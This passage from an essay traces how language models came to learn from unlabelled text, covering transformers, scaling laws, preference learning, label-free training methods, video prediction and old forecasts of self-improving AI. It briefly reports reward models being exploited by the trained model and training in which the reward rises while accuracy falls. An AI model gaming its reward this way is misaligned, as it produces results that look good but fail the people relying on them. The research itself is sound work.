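aᵢⱼ = e^(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ e^(qᵢ·kₘ/√d)

where d is the length of the queries and keys, and the sum covers all the words that word i can use. The output for word i is the average of the values v, weighted by aᵢⱼ. For example, suppose "it" in "The dog barked because it" has a score of 2 for "dog" and 0 for "barked" and "because", and ignore the other words. The weights are then 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, so the new representation of "it" consists mostly of information about the dog. In a language model, a word can only use itself and the words before it, since otherwise the network could look up the answer.

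The drawback that Sutskever had described remains, since doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons. But a graphics processor can make the comparisons in parallel, so it can train on all the words of a text at once. Information from a distant word can also arrive in one step, without having to be preserved through hundreds of updates to a hidden state.

The transformer came from supervised learning. Vaswani and colleagues designed it for translation and trained it on sentences paired with human translations. Their largest model set a record for English-to-German translation after three and a half days of training on eight graphics processors.

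### From one unit to every task

In work published two months before the transformer appeared, Alec Radford (first author on the DCGAN paper), Rafal Jozefowicz and Sutskever at OpenAI trained a recurrent network for a month to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. One of its 4,096 units turned out to track whether a review was positive or negative. A classifier that used only this unit was right about 92% of the time on IMDB reviews, slightly below the best systems. When the researchers fixed the unit at a positive or negative value, the network generated reviews with the matching sentiment.

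The network had therefore learned something about opinions by predicting characters, since happy and angry customers choose different words. But it was trained only on reviews, and its features were much less useful for other kinds of text.

In January 2018, Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder published ULMFiT, which pretrained a recurrent network on Wikipedia and then fine-tuned it. *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (Merity, Keskar and Socher, 2017) had introduced the LSTM they used and reduced perplexity on the Penn Treebank to 57.3. ULMFiT's error on IMDB was 4.6%, compared with 7.2% for Dai and Le, so next-word pretraining was already producing large gains without the transformer.

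OpenAI's first GPT followed in June. It was a transformer with 117 million weights that learned to predict the next word piece in about 7,000 unpublished books, from the collection that Kiros and colleagues had used for skip-thought vectors. After fine-tuning, it set records on 9 of 12 language tasks, often against systems that researchers had designed for a single task. OpenAI also measured what the ingredients were worth, using an average score over several tasks:

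| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full model | 74.7 |
| LSTM in place of the transformer | 69.1 |
| Transformer without pretraining | 59.9 |

Pretraining added almost 15 points, while the transformer added less than 6. The older idea, pretraining, therefore mattered more than the new architecture, at least for a model of this size, though the transformer also made much larger models practical.

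Google's BERT, from October 2018, replaced next-word prediction with masked prediction, which hides 15% of the word pieces and predicts them from the text on both sides. On GLUE, a collection of language tasks, BERT scored 80.5 and GPT 72.8, but BERT's largest version also had about three times as many weights and was trained on more text. On one GLUE task with about 390,000 labelled examples, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the best earlier system was 80.6% accurate, GPT 82.1% and BERT 86.7%. Pretraining on text still helped with that many labels, unlike earlier pretraining on images.

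### Tasks in the prompt

GPT and BERT still needed labelled examples for each task. OpenAI's GPT-2, published in February 2019, had 1.5 billion weights and learned from about 8 million web pages. OpenAI tested it without fine-tuning. To get a summary, for example, the researchers added "TL;DR:" (too long; didn't read) to the end of an article and let the model continue.

GPT-2's results were mixed. It had a perplexity of 35.8 on the Penn Treebank without training on it, beating the existing record of 46.5. But its summaries were barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article. Its translations from French beat those of several earlier unsupervised systems, though the best such system did much better.

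GPT-3, from May 2020, had 175 billion weights and learned from 300 billion word pieces. It could often pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. For example, if a prompt pairs "dog" with "chien" and "cat" with "chat", then ends with "horse", the most probable next word is "cheval". This is called in-context learning, and it doesn't change the model's weights. One explanation is that web pages contain many lists, translations and questions with answers, so recognising and continuing such patterns helps to predict the next word.

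Without task-specific training, GPT-3 answered 64.3% of a set of trivia questions correctly with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. On SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, it scored 71.8 with 32 examples per task, again without training for the tasks. A BERT model fine-tuned on the full training sets scored 69.0, but the best fine-tuned system in 2020 was still far ahead at 89.0. GPT-3 did no better than chance at telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

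### Scaling laws

OpenAI had reasons to expect that a larger model would be better. In January 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, reported that a language model's loss falls smoothly with the amount of computation C used to train it:

L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

where C₀ is a constant. Doubling the computation multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.050) ≈ 0.966, a reduction of 3.4%. The researchers found the same regular pattern over many orders of magnitude, as long as the model size and the amount of text grew along with the computation.

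In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a formula that treats the number of weights N and the number of word pieces D separately:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The first term is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite text, because nobody can predict exactly what people will write. The other terms are the extra loss from having too small a model and too little text. A later re-analysis of the same experiments found somewhat different constants, including about 1.82 for the first term.

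DeepMind used the work to train Chinchilla, which has 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion word pieces. For these values, the formula gives

1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16 ≈ 1.94

Training computation is roughly proportional to N times D, so doubling it allows about 1.4 times as many weights and 1.4 times as much text. That lowers the loss from 1.94 to 1.91, or by 1.3%, and shrinks the part above the floor by about 10%. Halving that part takes about a hundred times as much computation.

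Small improvements in loss like these can accompany large differences in ability. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3 with 13 billion weights on the same amount of text as the full model. By DeepMind's formula, which fits these models only roughly, their losses should differ by about 4%. The smaller model got about half of its two-digit additions right, while the full one got practically all of them. The formula predicts the loss well but doesn't predict which abilities will come with it.

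### Why text came first

Words are already abstract. The word "dog" leaves out the pose, lighting and fur texture that a network has to learn to ignore in a photograph. People also tend to write about things that matter to them, which makes much of what a language model has to predict worth knowing.

Jozefowicz and colleagues' perplexity of 30 corresponds to about 4.9 bits per word. In January 2016, van den Oord and colleagues' best model needed about 3.6 bits for each colour value of an ImageNet photograph shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, or about 45,000 bits for the whole picture. A thumbnail therefore contained roughly as much unpredictable detail as 9,000 words of news, though most of that detail concerns the exact shade of each pixel.

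Words are also discrete, so a language model can give "cat" and "dog" a probability of 0.5 each instead of blurring them together. Discreteness cannot be the whole explanation, though, because van den Oord and colleagues' network also assigned probabilities to discrete pixel values.

Predicting pixels does work to some extent. Dai and Le also trained an LSTM to predict the next row of pixels in small photographs, and this pretraining reduced its classification error from 26.0% to 18.0%. In 2020 OpenAI trained a GPT-style transformer with 6.8 billion weights to predict pixels one at a time. A linear probe on its features was 72.0% accurate on ImageNet, whereas a probe on SimCLR's features reached 76.5% with 375 million weights. The objective that had worked well for text could teach a network about objects, but it needed far more computation than methods that let the network ignore the details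 of an image.

### Pretraining in 2026

Pretraining on text is still the first stage in building large language models in 2026, though developers now add a great deal of reinforcement learning and human feedback. The scaling laws have always implied that pretraining has diminishing returns, with each further improvement taking more compute than the last. Researchers disagree about whether returns are falling faster than the laws predict.

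The laws held for at least a few years after 2020. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computation. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024 with about 120 times as much computation as GPT-3 and used scaling laws to choose the model's size.

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 as its largest model yet, is the best public example of how expensive it had become to improve a model at competition mathematics through pretraining. OpenAI presented it as an advance in scaling unsupervised learning. It was 36.7% accurate on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o, so more pretraining clearly helped. But OpenAI charged developers 30 times as much for input text as it did for GPT-4o, and the far cheaper o3-mini, which had gone through extensive reinforcement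 learning, reached 87.3%. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its service for developers that July.

Researchers disagree about what comes next. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), Sutskever considers 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and expects another age of research from 2026, give or take a few years. In the same month, Oriol Vinyals, his co-author on the 2014 LSTM work, credited better pretraining for much of the improvement in Google's Gemini 3 and said he saw no limit ahead. Both have a stake in the answer. Sutskever runs a company that has raised $3 billion, too little to outspend the largest developers, and Vinyals helps lead Gemini at one of them. Neither published the prediction losses that would settle it, and the leading American companies no longer disclose the size or training data of their best models.

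## What still depends on people, and what is still learned poorly

Next-word prediction needs no labels, but people wrote nearly all of the text that language models have learned from. Developers then train these models further on human-written answers, human judgements, or problems with known solutions. Networks can also learn from video without labels, but so far they have learned much less from it than from text.

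### Is human text a kind of label?

A web page with an English sentence next to its French translation gives a model an input and a correct output, just as a labelled data set would. OpenAI found translations of this kind in GPT-2's training text. Forum posts that end with a summary and textbooks with solutions to their exercises also pair inputs with outputs. On this view, pretraining is supervised learning on an enormous, untidy collection of tasks. Words are also already abstract, so people have done some of the work of representation in advance.

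But nobody wrote this text as labels. Most sentences don't answer any question, and the network isn't told which ones do. The text also contains errors, jokes and lies, which training treats the same as correct answers. By McAllester's standard, text counts as unlabelled because it exists in massive quantities and nobody has to annotate it. If human choices were enough to make learning supervised, hardly any learning would be unsupervised, since people also decide what to photograph.

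The second argument is the relevant one for developers who want to avoid paying for labels. But in 2015 LeCun and colleagues hoped that machines would discover the structure of the world by observing it, as animals do. A language model learns mostly from what people have already observed and written down, so its success is weaker evidence that machines can learn this way than the success of a system trained on video would be.

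### How much text is left

The supply of human text is also limited. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* estimates that there are about 300 trillion word pieces of public human text good enough for training, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion, or about a twentieth of the central estimate. In the paper behind this estimate, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) expected language models to use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. The leading developers no longer disclose how much text they use, so outsiders can't tell how close they are to using it all.

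Counting new web pages overstates how much new human text they add. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four pages a web crawler could read in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. These estimates rely on a program that detects AI text, though the researchers corrected for its errors.

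Running out of new human text would not necessarily stop progress. Villalobos and colleagues suggest that developers could use synthetic text, transfer learning from fields with more data, and methods that learn more from each word. But synthetic text does not completely remove the dependence on people. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) trains generators to produce new text from human documents, and stresses that the new text must stay faithful to its source.

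### Training after pretraining

A pretrained language model continues text, which doesn't always help the person using it. Given the question "How do I stop my dog barking?", it may produce three more questions about dogs, because questions often appear in lists. Developers correct this with instruction tuning, in which people write requests with good answers and the model learns to predict the answers word by word. This is ordinary supervised learning that starts from a pretrained network.

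Writing good answers is slow, and it is usually easier to say which of two answers is better. In preference learning, people compare answers that the model has produced. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r, so that the probability of people preferring answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

A lead of one point therefore corresponds to a probability of about 73%. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to maximise

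E[r] − β KL(new model ‖ old model)

The second term penalises the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Without it, training tends to produce answers that the reward model scores highly but people wouldn't like.

OpenAI's InstructGPT, from early 2022, showed how much a small amount of human feedback could achieve. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's own, covering a few tens of thousands of prompts. Evaluators then preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The smaller model is very unlikely to have contained more knowledge than GPT-3, but it was better at doing what people asked, so GPT-3 must have had a lot of ability that ordinary requests did not bring out.

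Developers soon used far more feedback. Meta trained its Llama 2 chat models on nearly 30,000 demonstrations and 3 million human preferences, according to *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025).

For mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer, so people don't have to judge each one. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program gives each a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. In the method that the Chinese company DeepSeek used, the training signal for a solution is

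A = (its reward − average reward) / standard deviation

where the average and standard deviation cover all the solutions to the same problem. If 4 of 16 solutions are right, each right one gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the right ones more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem.

DeepSeek applied this directly to a pretrained model in January 2025. The result, R1-Zero, improved from about 16% to over 70% on the AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. Nobody had shown it how to reason through the problems, but people still had to collect the problems and supply the correct answers, as Zhao, Wu and colleagues point out in *Absolute Zero* (2025). DeepSeek also used thousands of worked solutions and some preference learning for R1, the version it released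 for general use, partly because R1-Zero's solutions were hard to read.

### Replacing the labels

Since 2025 researchers have tried to remove the labels from this stage too. Wen and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, had a pretrained model label its own training examples. Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), looks for the set of labels with the highest score

U = α Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

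The first term is high if the model can predict each label yᵢ from the others. For example, if one label states that honesty is less harmful than lying, the model assigns a higher probability to a label stating that writing correct code is less harmful than cheating on the tests. The second term counts contradictions, such as labelling two different answers to a sum as correct. Without this term, the search sometimes gives every example the same label.

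Trying every combination of labels would take far too long, so the search starts from about eight random labels and adds or changes one at a time. It usually keeps a change only if the score rises. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the labels it had found:

| Task | Accuracy with supplied labels | Accuracy with ICM labels |
|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school mathematics problems | 78.1% | 77.0% |
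| Recognising common misconceptions | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| Guessing the sex of a blog's author | 80.5% | 79.7% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless answer | 65.5% | 68.0% |

The supplied labels were the benchmarks' correct answers in every row except the last, where each example had one crowdworker's opinion. People guessed the bloggers' sex correctly only 60% of the time, so in that task the method brought out an ability that human labellers lacked.

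Wen and colleagues also used a version of the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it matched an assistant trained with Anthropic's human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. Another reward model, rather than people, judged the results.

ICM can only find concepts that already stand out to the model. When the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one containing the word "sun", ICM did no better than guessing. More worryingly, something other than the truth may stand out. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested several label-free methods on political statements, including a related method that needs less compute than ICM. Most of the methods sorted the statements by political leaning even when the prompt asked whether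 they were factually correct. The methods also became less reliable when nearly all the training examples had the same correct label, as they would in a search for rare malicious code.

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the answer key in reinforcement learning with a vote. The model answers each question 64 times, and the most common answer counts as correct. Solutions that reach it get a reward of 1, and the others get 0. The researchers trained on the test questions, without their answers. A version of the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Its score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

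The method worked on the AIME although the vote was initially right on only 37% of the problems. Even then, 92% of the rewards were right, because a wrong vote can still produce correct rewards. Suppose the correct answer is 12, the model's most common answer is 7, and its other answers are scattered. The answers of 7 wrongly get a reward, but all the other wrong answers correctly get none.

Part of the improvement probably came from better presentation. On the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels, a smaller Qwen model's average solution shrank from 2,339 word pieces before training to 624 after. The limit was 3,072, so the untrained model had probably often rambled until it ran out of space. Its accuracy rose by 45 points on these problems but by only 17 on the hardest level.

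Absolute Zero also removes the human-written problems. Zhao and colleagues had one model both invent programming puzzles and solve them. Each puzzle involves a program, an input and an output. For example, if the program reverses words, the input "dog" gives the output "god". The model has to work out the output from the program and input, find an input that produces a given output, or write the program from several examples. Python runs the programs and checks the answers. The reward for inventing a puzzle is

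0 if the model always or never solves it, and otherwise 1 − (share of attempts that succeed)

so the best puzzles are hard but not impossible.

A Qwen programming model with 7 billion weights improved from 40.2 to 50.4 on an average of programming and mathematics benchmarks after training on puzzles it generated itself. The best comparable model trained on human-selected problems scored 48.6. The puzzles involved only code, but most of the improvement was in mathematics. Meta's Llama 3.1, which started out much weaker, improved only from 16.0 to 19.2, compared with 20.5 when trained on human-selected problems. The self-generated puzzles therefore worked better on the model that had already learned a lot about code.

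### What the extra training adds

Several later studies suggest that such training mostly brings out what the model had learned in pretraining. This is easiest to see with majority voting. Suppose the most common answer has a probability of p. In the analysis by He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, training pushes it towards

p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

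With β = 1, an answer that starts with a probability of 40% moves towards 64%, then 83%, then 93%, whether it is right or wrong. In practice, each training step moves the probability only part of this distance, but in the same direction.

He et al. trained a small Qwen model separately on each of 25 problems, using its own confidence as the reward. In 22 cases the model only became more certain of the answer it had started with, right or wrong. In larger experiments, using the majority vote as the reward at first worked as well as training with correct answers, but then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. Even with the most stable settings, training broke down after about 1,000 steps. The criticism is more credible because Yuxin Zuo, who led this project, is also the first author of the original work on majority voting.

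Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that the bias from popular mistakes is generally impossible to identify without outside supervision. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore uses tools to check solutions, which can stop a popular wrong answer from winning the vote. Absolute Zero has such a check built in, because it verifies answers by running Python, and the result doesn't depend on the model's confidence. He and colleagues found early signs that rewards from outside the model can avoid the collapse.

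A related criticism applies even when the answers are known to be correct. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem, its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

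A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will almost certainly fail in one attempt, but it has a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning improved results on single attempts, but the original models did better than the trained ones when given many attempts. On one set of science and mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version after 128 attempts. The training made some good solutions more common but lost others.

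Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the original model's solutions to 25 school problems that it rarely got right, and found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of them. But it is generous to say a model can solve a problem if it succeeds within 128 attempts. Someone who needs an answer and can't check it benefits a great deal from a model that gets it right the first time.

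*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports improvements even when the model gets 256 attempts at a problem. Its method finds problems at the edge of the model's ability and adds guidance from a teacher before the reinforcement learning. The new reasoning therefore came partly from outside the model, which fits Yue and colleagues' finding that a model can learn new methods from a stronger one.

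*Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that random rewards, which contain no information, raised the MATH-500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The best-known results for majority voting come from the same model. It may have seen the test before, since it could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. The gains from random rewards largely vanished on the 2025 AIME, which is newer than the model.

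Memorised tests can't be the whole explanation. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) used random rewards to train a version of OLMo-2, an open model, on prompts made of an instruction to solve a mathematics problem followed by random word pieces. Its accuracy on real problems still rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Neither the prompts nor the rewards could have taught the model any mathematics, so it must have had most of that ability already.

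This makes the label-free results less impressive as examples of learning, though they are stronger evidence about pretraining. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) describes methods like ICM as unsupervised on their own but semi-supervised when the whole training process is considered.

### Words heard and words read

Children learn language from far fewer words than language models do. By common estimates, a child hears about 2 to 7 million words a year, so even a child in a talkative household takes about 14 years to hear 100 million. Llama 3.1 was trained on 15 trillion word pieces, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is over 100,000 times as many.

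Since 2023 the BabyLM Challenge has asked researchers to train language models on fewer than 100 million words, or fewer than 10 million in a harder version. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) calls these amounts developmentally realistic. The texts were less realistic, since only 39% of the text in the first training collections resembled what children hear, according to *BabyBabelLM* (2025). Much of the rest came from sources such as Wikipedia.

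Models need surprisingly little data to learn grammar. In 2023 the winning model chose the grammatical sentence from a pair about as well as Llama 2, which had learned from 2 trillion word pieces. The best approach in 2024 combined next-word prediction with masked prediction. But entries that used more computation generally did better, and they often used it to go through the same text many times, which a child can't do. Grammar is also only part of what a large model learns, and a hundred million words can't contain all the facts needed for a broad trivia test.

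Children also see, touch and talk to people, and one BabyLM track lets models learn from images as well as text. In 2024, no entry in that track beat the organisers' own baselines, though this may reflect the methods more than the value of pictures. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a new track covering English, Dutch and Chinese, which will help show whether the results depend on English.

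### Predicting video

Video is closer to what a child or an animal observes, and there is an enormous amount of it. But nobody can predict every pixel of the next frame. LeCun prefers to have the network predict a representation of what is missing, so that it can ignore unpredictable details such as the movement of individual leaves. He calls this a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA.

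V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in June 2025, hides parts of a video and minimises

‖P(E(visible parts), positions) − E′(whole video)‖

at the hidden positions. E is the encoder that turns video into representations, and P predicts the missing ones. The targets come from E′, a slowly updated copy of E that helps to prevent collapse, as in self-distillation.

Meta trained the network on over a million hours of internet video. With a classifier added, it recognised movements such as pushing or turning an object with 77.3% accuracy, according to *V-JEPA 2* (2025). It also set a record for predicting what a person in a kitchen would do next, scoring 39.7 when allowed five guesses. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes the approach as a shift from generating the future to predicting the parts of it that matter.

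To control a robot, Meta added a second predictor that takes the robot's actions into account, and trained it on less than 62 hours of recordings of robot arms. The robot's goal is a photograph of the desired result. At each step, the program tries out many sequences of movements in the predictor and picks the one that minimises

‖predicted representation − representation of the goal‖

The robot then makes the first movement, takes a new picture and plans again.

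In two laboratories whose robots had contributed no training data, robot arms using this system could pick up objects and move them. Meta reported success rates of 65 to 80%. That is impressive with so little robot data, but the tasks were simple, and people provided photographs of the intermediate steps as well as the goal. The system was also sensitive to camera position. Nobody had labelled the 62 hours of video, but human operators had steered the robots in them.

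In November 2025 Randall Balestriero and LeCun published LeJEPA, which prevents collapse more simply. It penalises representations whose distribution differs from a standard normal distribution, so it doesn't need a slowly updated copy of the network. They tested it mainly on images, and it isn't yet clear how much it helps with planning.

How realistic a generated video looks is a poor guide to whether its physics is correct. Saman Motamed and colleagues filmed simple physical events, such as falling dominoes, and in January 2025 tested whether video generators could continue the recordings. A score of 100 meant that the generated video was as close to the real one as a second recording of the same event. The best generator scored below 30. OpenAI's Sora scored about 10, although an AI judge found its videos the hardest to distinguish from real ones. The test is strict, because a generator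 loses points for showing a different outcome that is also physically possible, and newer generators may do better.

Researchers at ByteDance found one reason for such errors by training generators on simple simulations. The generators were almost perfect when objects moved at speeds similar to those in training, but much worse outside that range. In one experiment, generators trained only on red balls and blue squares often turned a blue ball into a blue square. They had apparently matched the scene to similar examples instead of learning the general rule that objects keep their shape.

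Predicting representations has done better on some physics tests. In February 2025 Quentin Garrido and colleagues at Meta tested the first V-JEPA on pairs of videos. One video in each pair showed a possible event and the other an impossible one, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. The network's prediction error was higher for the impossible video in 98% of pairs. But in a harder test that Meta researchers published four months later, most of the models tested did little better than guessing, while people were nearly perfect.

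### Are language models enough?

LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company that builds world models, systems that predict how the world will change. He argues that language models alone will not reach human-level intelligence. He has a financial interest in being right, but he argued much the same years before founding the company.

His main argument is about data. He estimates that about 2 megabytes per second reach a child's brain through the eyes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, which gives

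16,000 × 3,600 × 2 million ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes

This is roughly as much as all the text used to train a large language model, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. LeCun concludes that most of what we know about the physical world comes from observation, and that much of it never appears in writing. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours because she already knows how objects move. He thinks an intelligent system needs a model of the world that lets it predict the results of its actions, and that next-word prediction is a poor way to build one.

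LeCun's byte count has the same weakness as his cake analogy, since most of the bytes in a video describe details that don't matter. People who are blind from birth receive far less visual data and still become fully intelligent. LeCun answers that touch also provides a lot of information, but the exact number of bytes then matters less to his argument.

His critics can also point to a failed prediction. In January 2022 he said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so even a much larger language model would never learn this. Within about a year, language models could answer questions about such situations. They had evidently learned more about the physical world from text than he thought possible.

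He also argues that errors accumulate. If each word has a probability e of taking an answer off course, and the model can't recover, an answer of n words stays correct with a probability of (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, this is only 37% after 1,000 words. But models can recover. During training, R1-Zero's solutions became both much longer and more accurate, and it often went back to correct its mistakes. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a language model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which requires long, careful proofs.

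LeCun can accept all this and still be right about robots, because describing how to clear a table is different from doing it, and mathematics is a field where symbols matter and answers are relatively easy to check. The best evidence against him would be robots that benefit from language models, and there is already some. In April 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence presented π0.5, which started from a network trained on images and text and then learned from robots controlled by people. Its robots could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes they had never been in, though not reliably.

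Part of the dispute is about what counts as a language model. π0.5 predicts movements as well as words, and many chatbots now learn from images and sound. If a system that combines next-word prediction with a model of the physical world reaches human-level intelligence, LeCun could say that language alone was not enough, and his critics could say that language models were the right place to start.

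## The argument from weak unsupervised learning to distant self-improving systems

LeCun's case against language models resembles an argument someone could have made in 2015, that self-improving systems were a long way off because machines learned so poorly without labels. A self-improving system is an AI system that makes itself or its successor more capable. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good suggested that such a machine could start an "intelligence explosion", because each version would be better than the last at designing the next one.

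The argument has four premises:

1. A system that improves itself has to learn from data that nobody has labelled for it.
2. In 2015 the methods for doing this were weak.
3. Better methods needed principles that nobody had discovered yet, and not just more data and computing power.
4. No other route to self-improvement would work.

If all four premises are true, self-improving systems had to wait for discoveries that nobody knew how to make. This argument is a reconstruction, and no writer of the time seems to have put the four premises together. LeCun came closest, but he was discussing "true AI" and common sense, not self-improving machines.

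### Who believed what

In an interview with the engineering magazine *Spectrum* (2015), LeCun said that some unsupervised techniques worked, but that people could beat them by collecting more data and using supervised learning. He added that the brain is much better at unsupervised learning, and concluded that artificial systems were "missing some very basic principles of biological learning".

That conclusion doesn't follow from the comparison alone. The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between its cells, while AlexNet had about 60 million weights. A system more than a million times smaller might do worse because it lacks the right principles, because it is too small, or for both reasons.

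In *L'apprentissage Profond*, the slides for his February 2016 inaugural lecture at the Collège de France, LeCun (2016) used the history of flight to explain why he was looking for principles. He recalled Clément Ader, who modelled his flying machines on the bat. One of them left the ground in 1890, 13 years before the Wright brothers flew, but Ader's designs never led to practical aircraft. LeCun advised drawing inspiration from the brain without copying it.

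A month later, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. A post on the technology site Slashdot claimed that true AI no longer needed any big breakthroughs. LeCun called this "completely, utterly, ridiculously wrong", according to Information Age's *DeepMind's AlphaGo victory not true AI, says Facebook's AI chief*. He said researchers had to solve unsupervised learning before they could even think about true AI, and that this was only the obstacle they knew about. He also questioned how much AlphaGo owed to records of human games. Netimperative contrasted this with a statement by DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis that the program had learned to discover new strategies for itself.

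The best-known argument that machines must learn mostly without labels came from Hinton. LeCun quoted it in his January 2017 slides. A person lives for about 10⁹ seconds and has about 10¹⁴ synapses, so

10¹⁴ / 10⁹ = 10⁵

and each second of life has to settle the strength of about 100,000 synapses. No parent can supply labels that fast, but the senses can supply that much data. The argument assumes that data have to determine each connection more or less separately. AlexNet is a counterexample, at least on a small scale. Its 60 million weights outnumbered the roughly ten million bits in ImageNet's labels, and it still classified new photographs well.

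Others thought that few pieces were missing, or at least that this was possible. In November 2016 Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI soon afterwards, argued in his essay *Prosaic AI Alignment* that people might build human-level AI without learning anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. In notes from 2015, Open Philanthropy listed programming among the tasks that machine learning might automate, and said that this could make software engineers much more productive. It did not present this as depending on progress in unsupervised learning.

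Even if true, the four premises would not show that self-improving systems were far off. That conclusion also depends on the undiscovered principles taking a long time to discover, and LeCun did not always think they would. In his November 2016 abstract for Robohub, he called learning from raw video or text the challenge of "the next several years". He seems to have been no closer to calling the problem solved in 2020, the year of GPT-3, when he told The Wall Street Journal that it was the most important problem in AI. The newspaper expected the work to take "years, if not decades".

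### What the surveys forecast

Two surveys from this period recorded what larger groups expected. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, both philosophers, ran theirs in 2012 and 2013. They asked people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and to say by what year there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of machine intelligence that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. Of the 549 people invited, 170 replied, many of whom had attended conferences on the theory of AI or on general AI. Among the 29 who replied from a list of the most cited AI researchers, the median year for a 50% chance was 2050.

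Müller and Bostrom also asked which kinds of research might contribute most to such a system, and respondents could choose several. About 40% chose neural networks, and about a third chose methods completely unknown at the time. A large minority of the experts therefore expected some missing discovery to matter.

In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at the field's two main conferences in 2015. Of the 1,634 people contacted, 352 replied. Grace's team asked when unaided machines would be able to do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The combined forecast gave a 10% chance within 9 years and a 50% chance within 45, or by about 2061. But when the team asked some of the researchers about the automation of every occupation instead, the date for a 50% chance was more than 120 years away. The two questions describe nearly the same situation,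 so neither date is very reliable.

The 2016 survey also asked about an intelligence explosion. The question presented an argument that if AI systems did nearly all research and development, the resulting feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. It then asked how likely this argument was to be broadly correct:

| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
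| Quite likely | 12% |
| Likely | 17% |
| About even | 21% |
| Unlikely | 24% |
| Quite unlikely | 26% |

Half of the respondents therefore thought the argument was probably wrong. But the question was about what would happen once AI did nearly all research, and the answers don't indicate when that would be.

Neither survey asked when AI systems would start improving themselves. That could happen well before machines can do every job, because AI research is only one profession. Researchers also underestimated how quickly language models would improve. They put a 50% chance on AI being able, by about 2026, to write a high-school history essay that would get good grades, but language models could do this by 2023.

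### Did better methods need new principles?

Unsupervised methods were weak in 2015, at least where labels were plentiful, but the claim that only unknown principles could improve them was mostly wrong for text. Next-word prediction was an established objective, and Dai and Le had already shown that it could prepare a network for other tasks.

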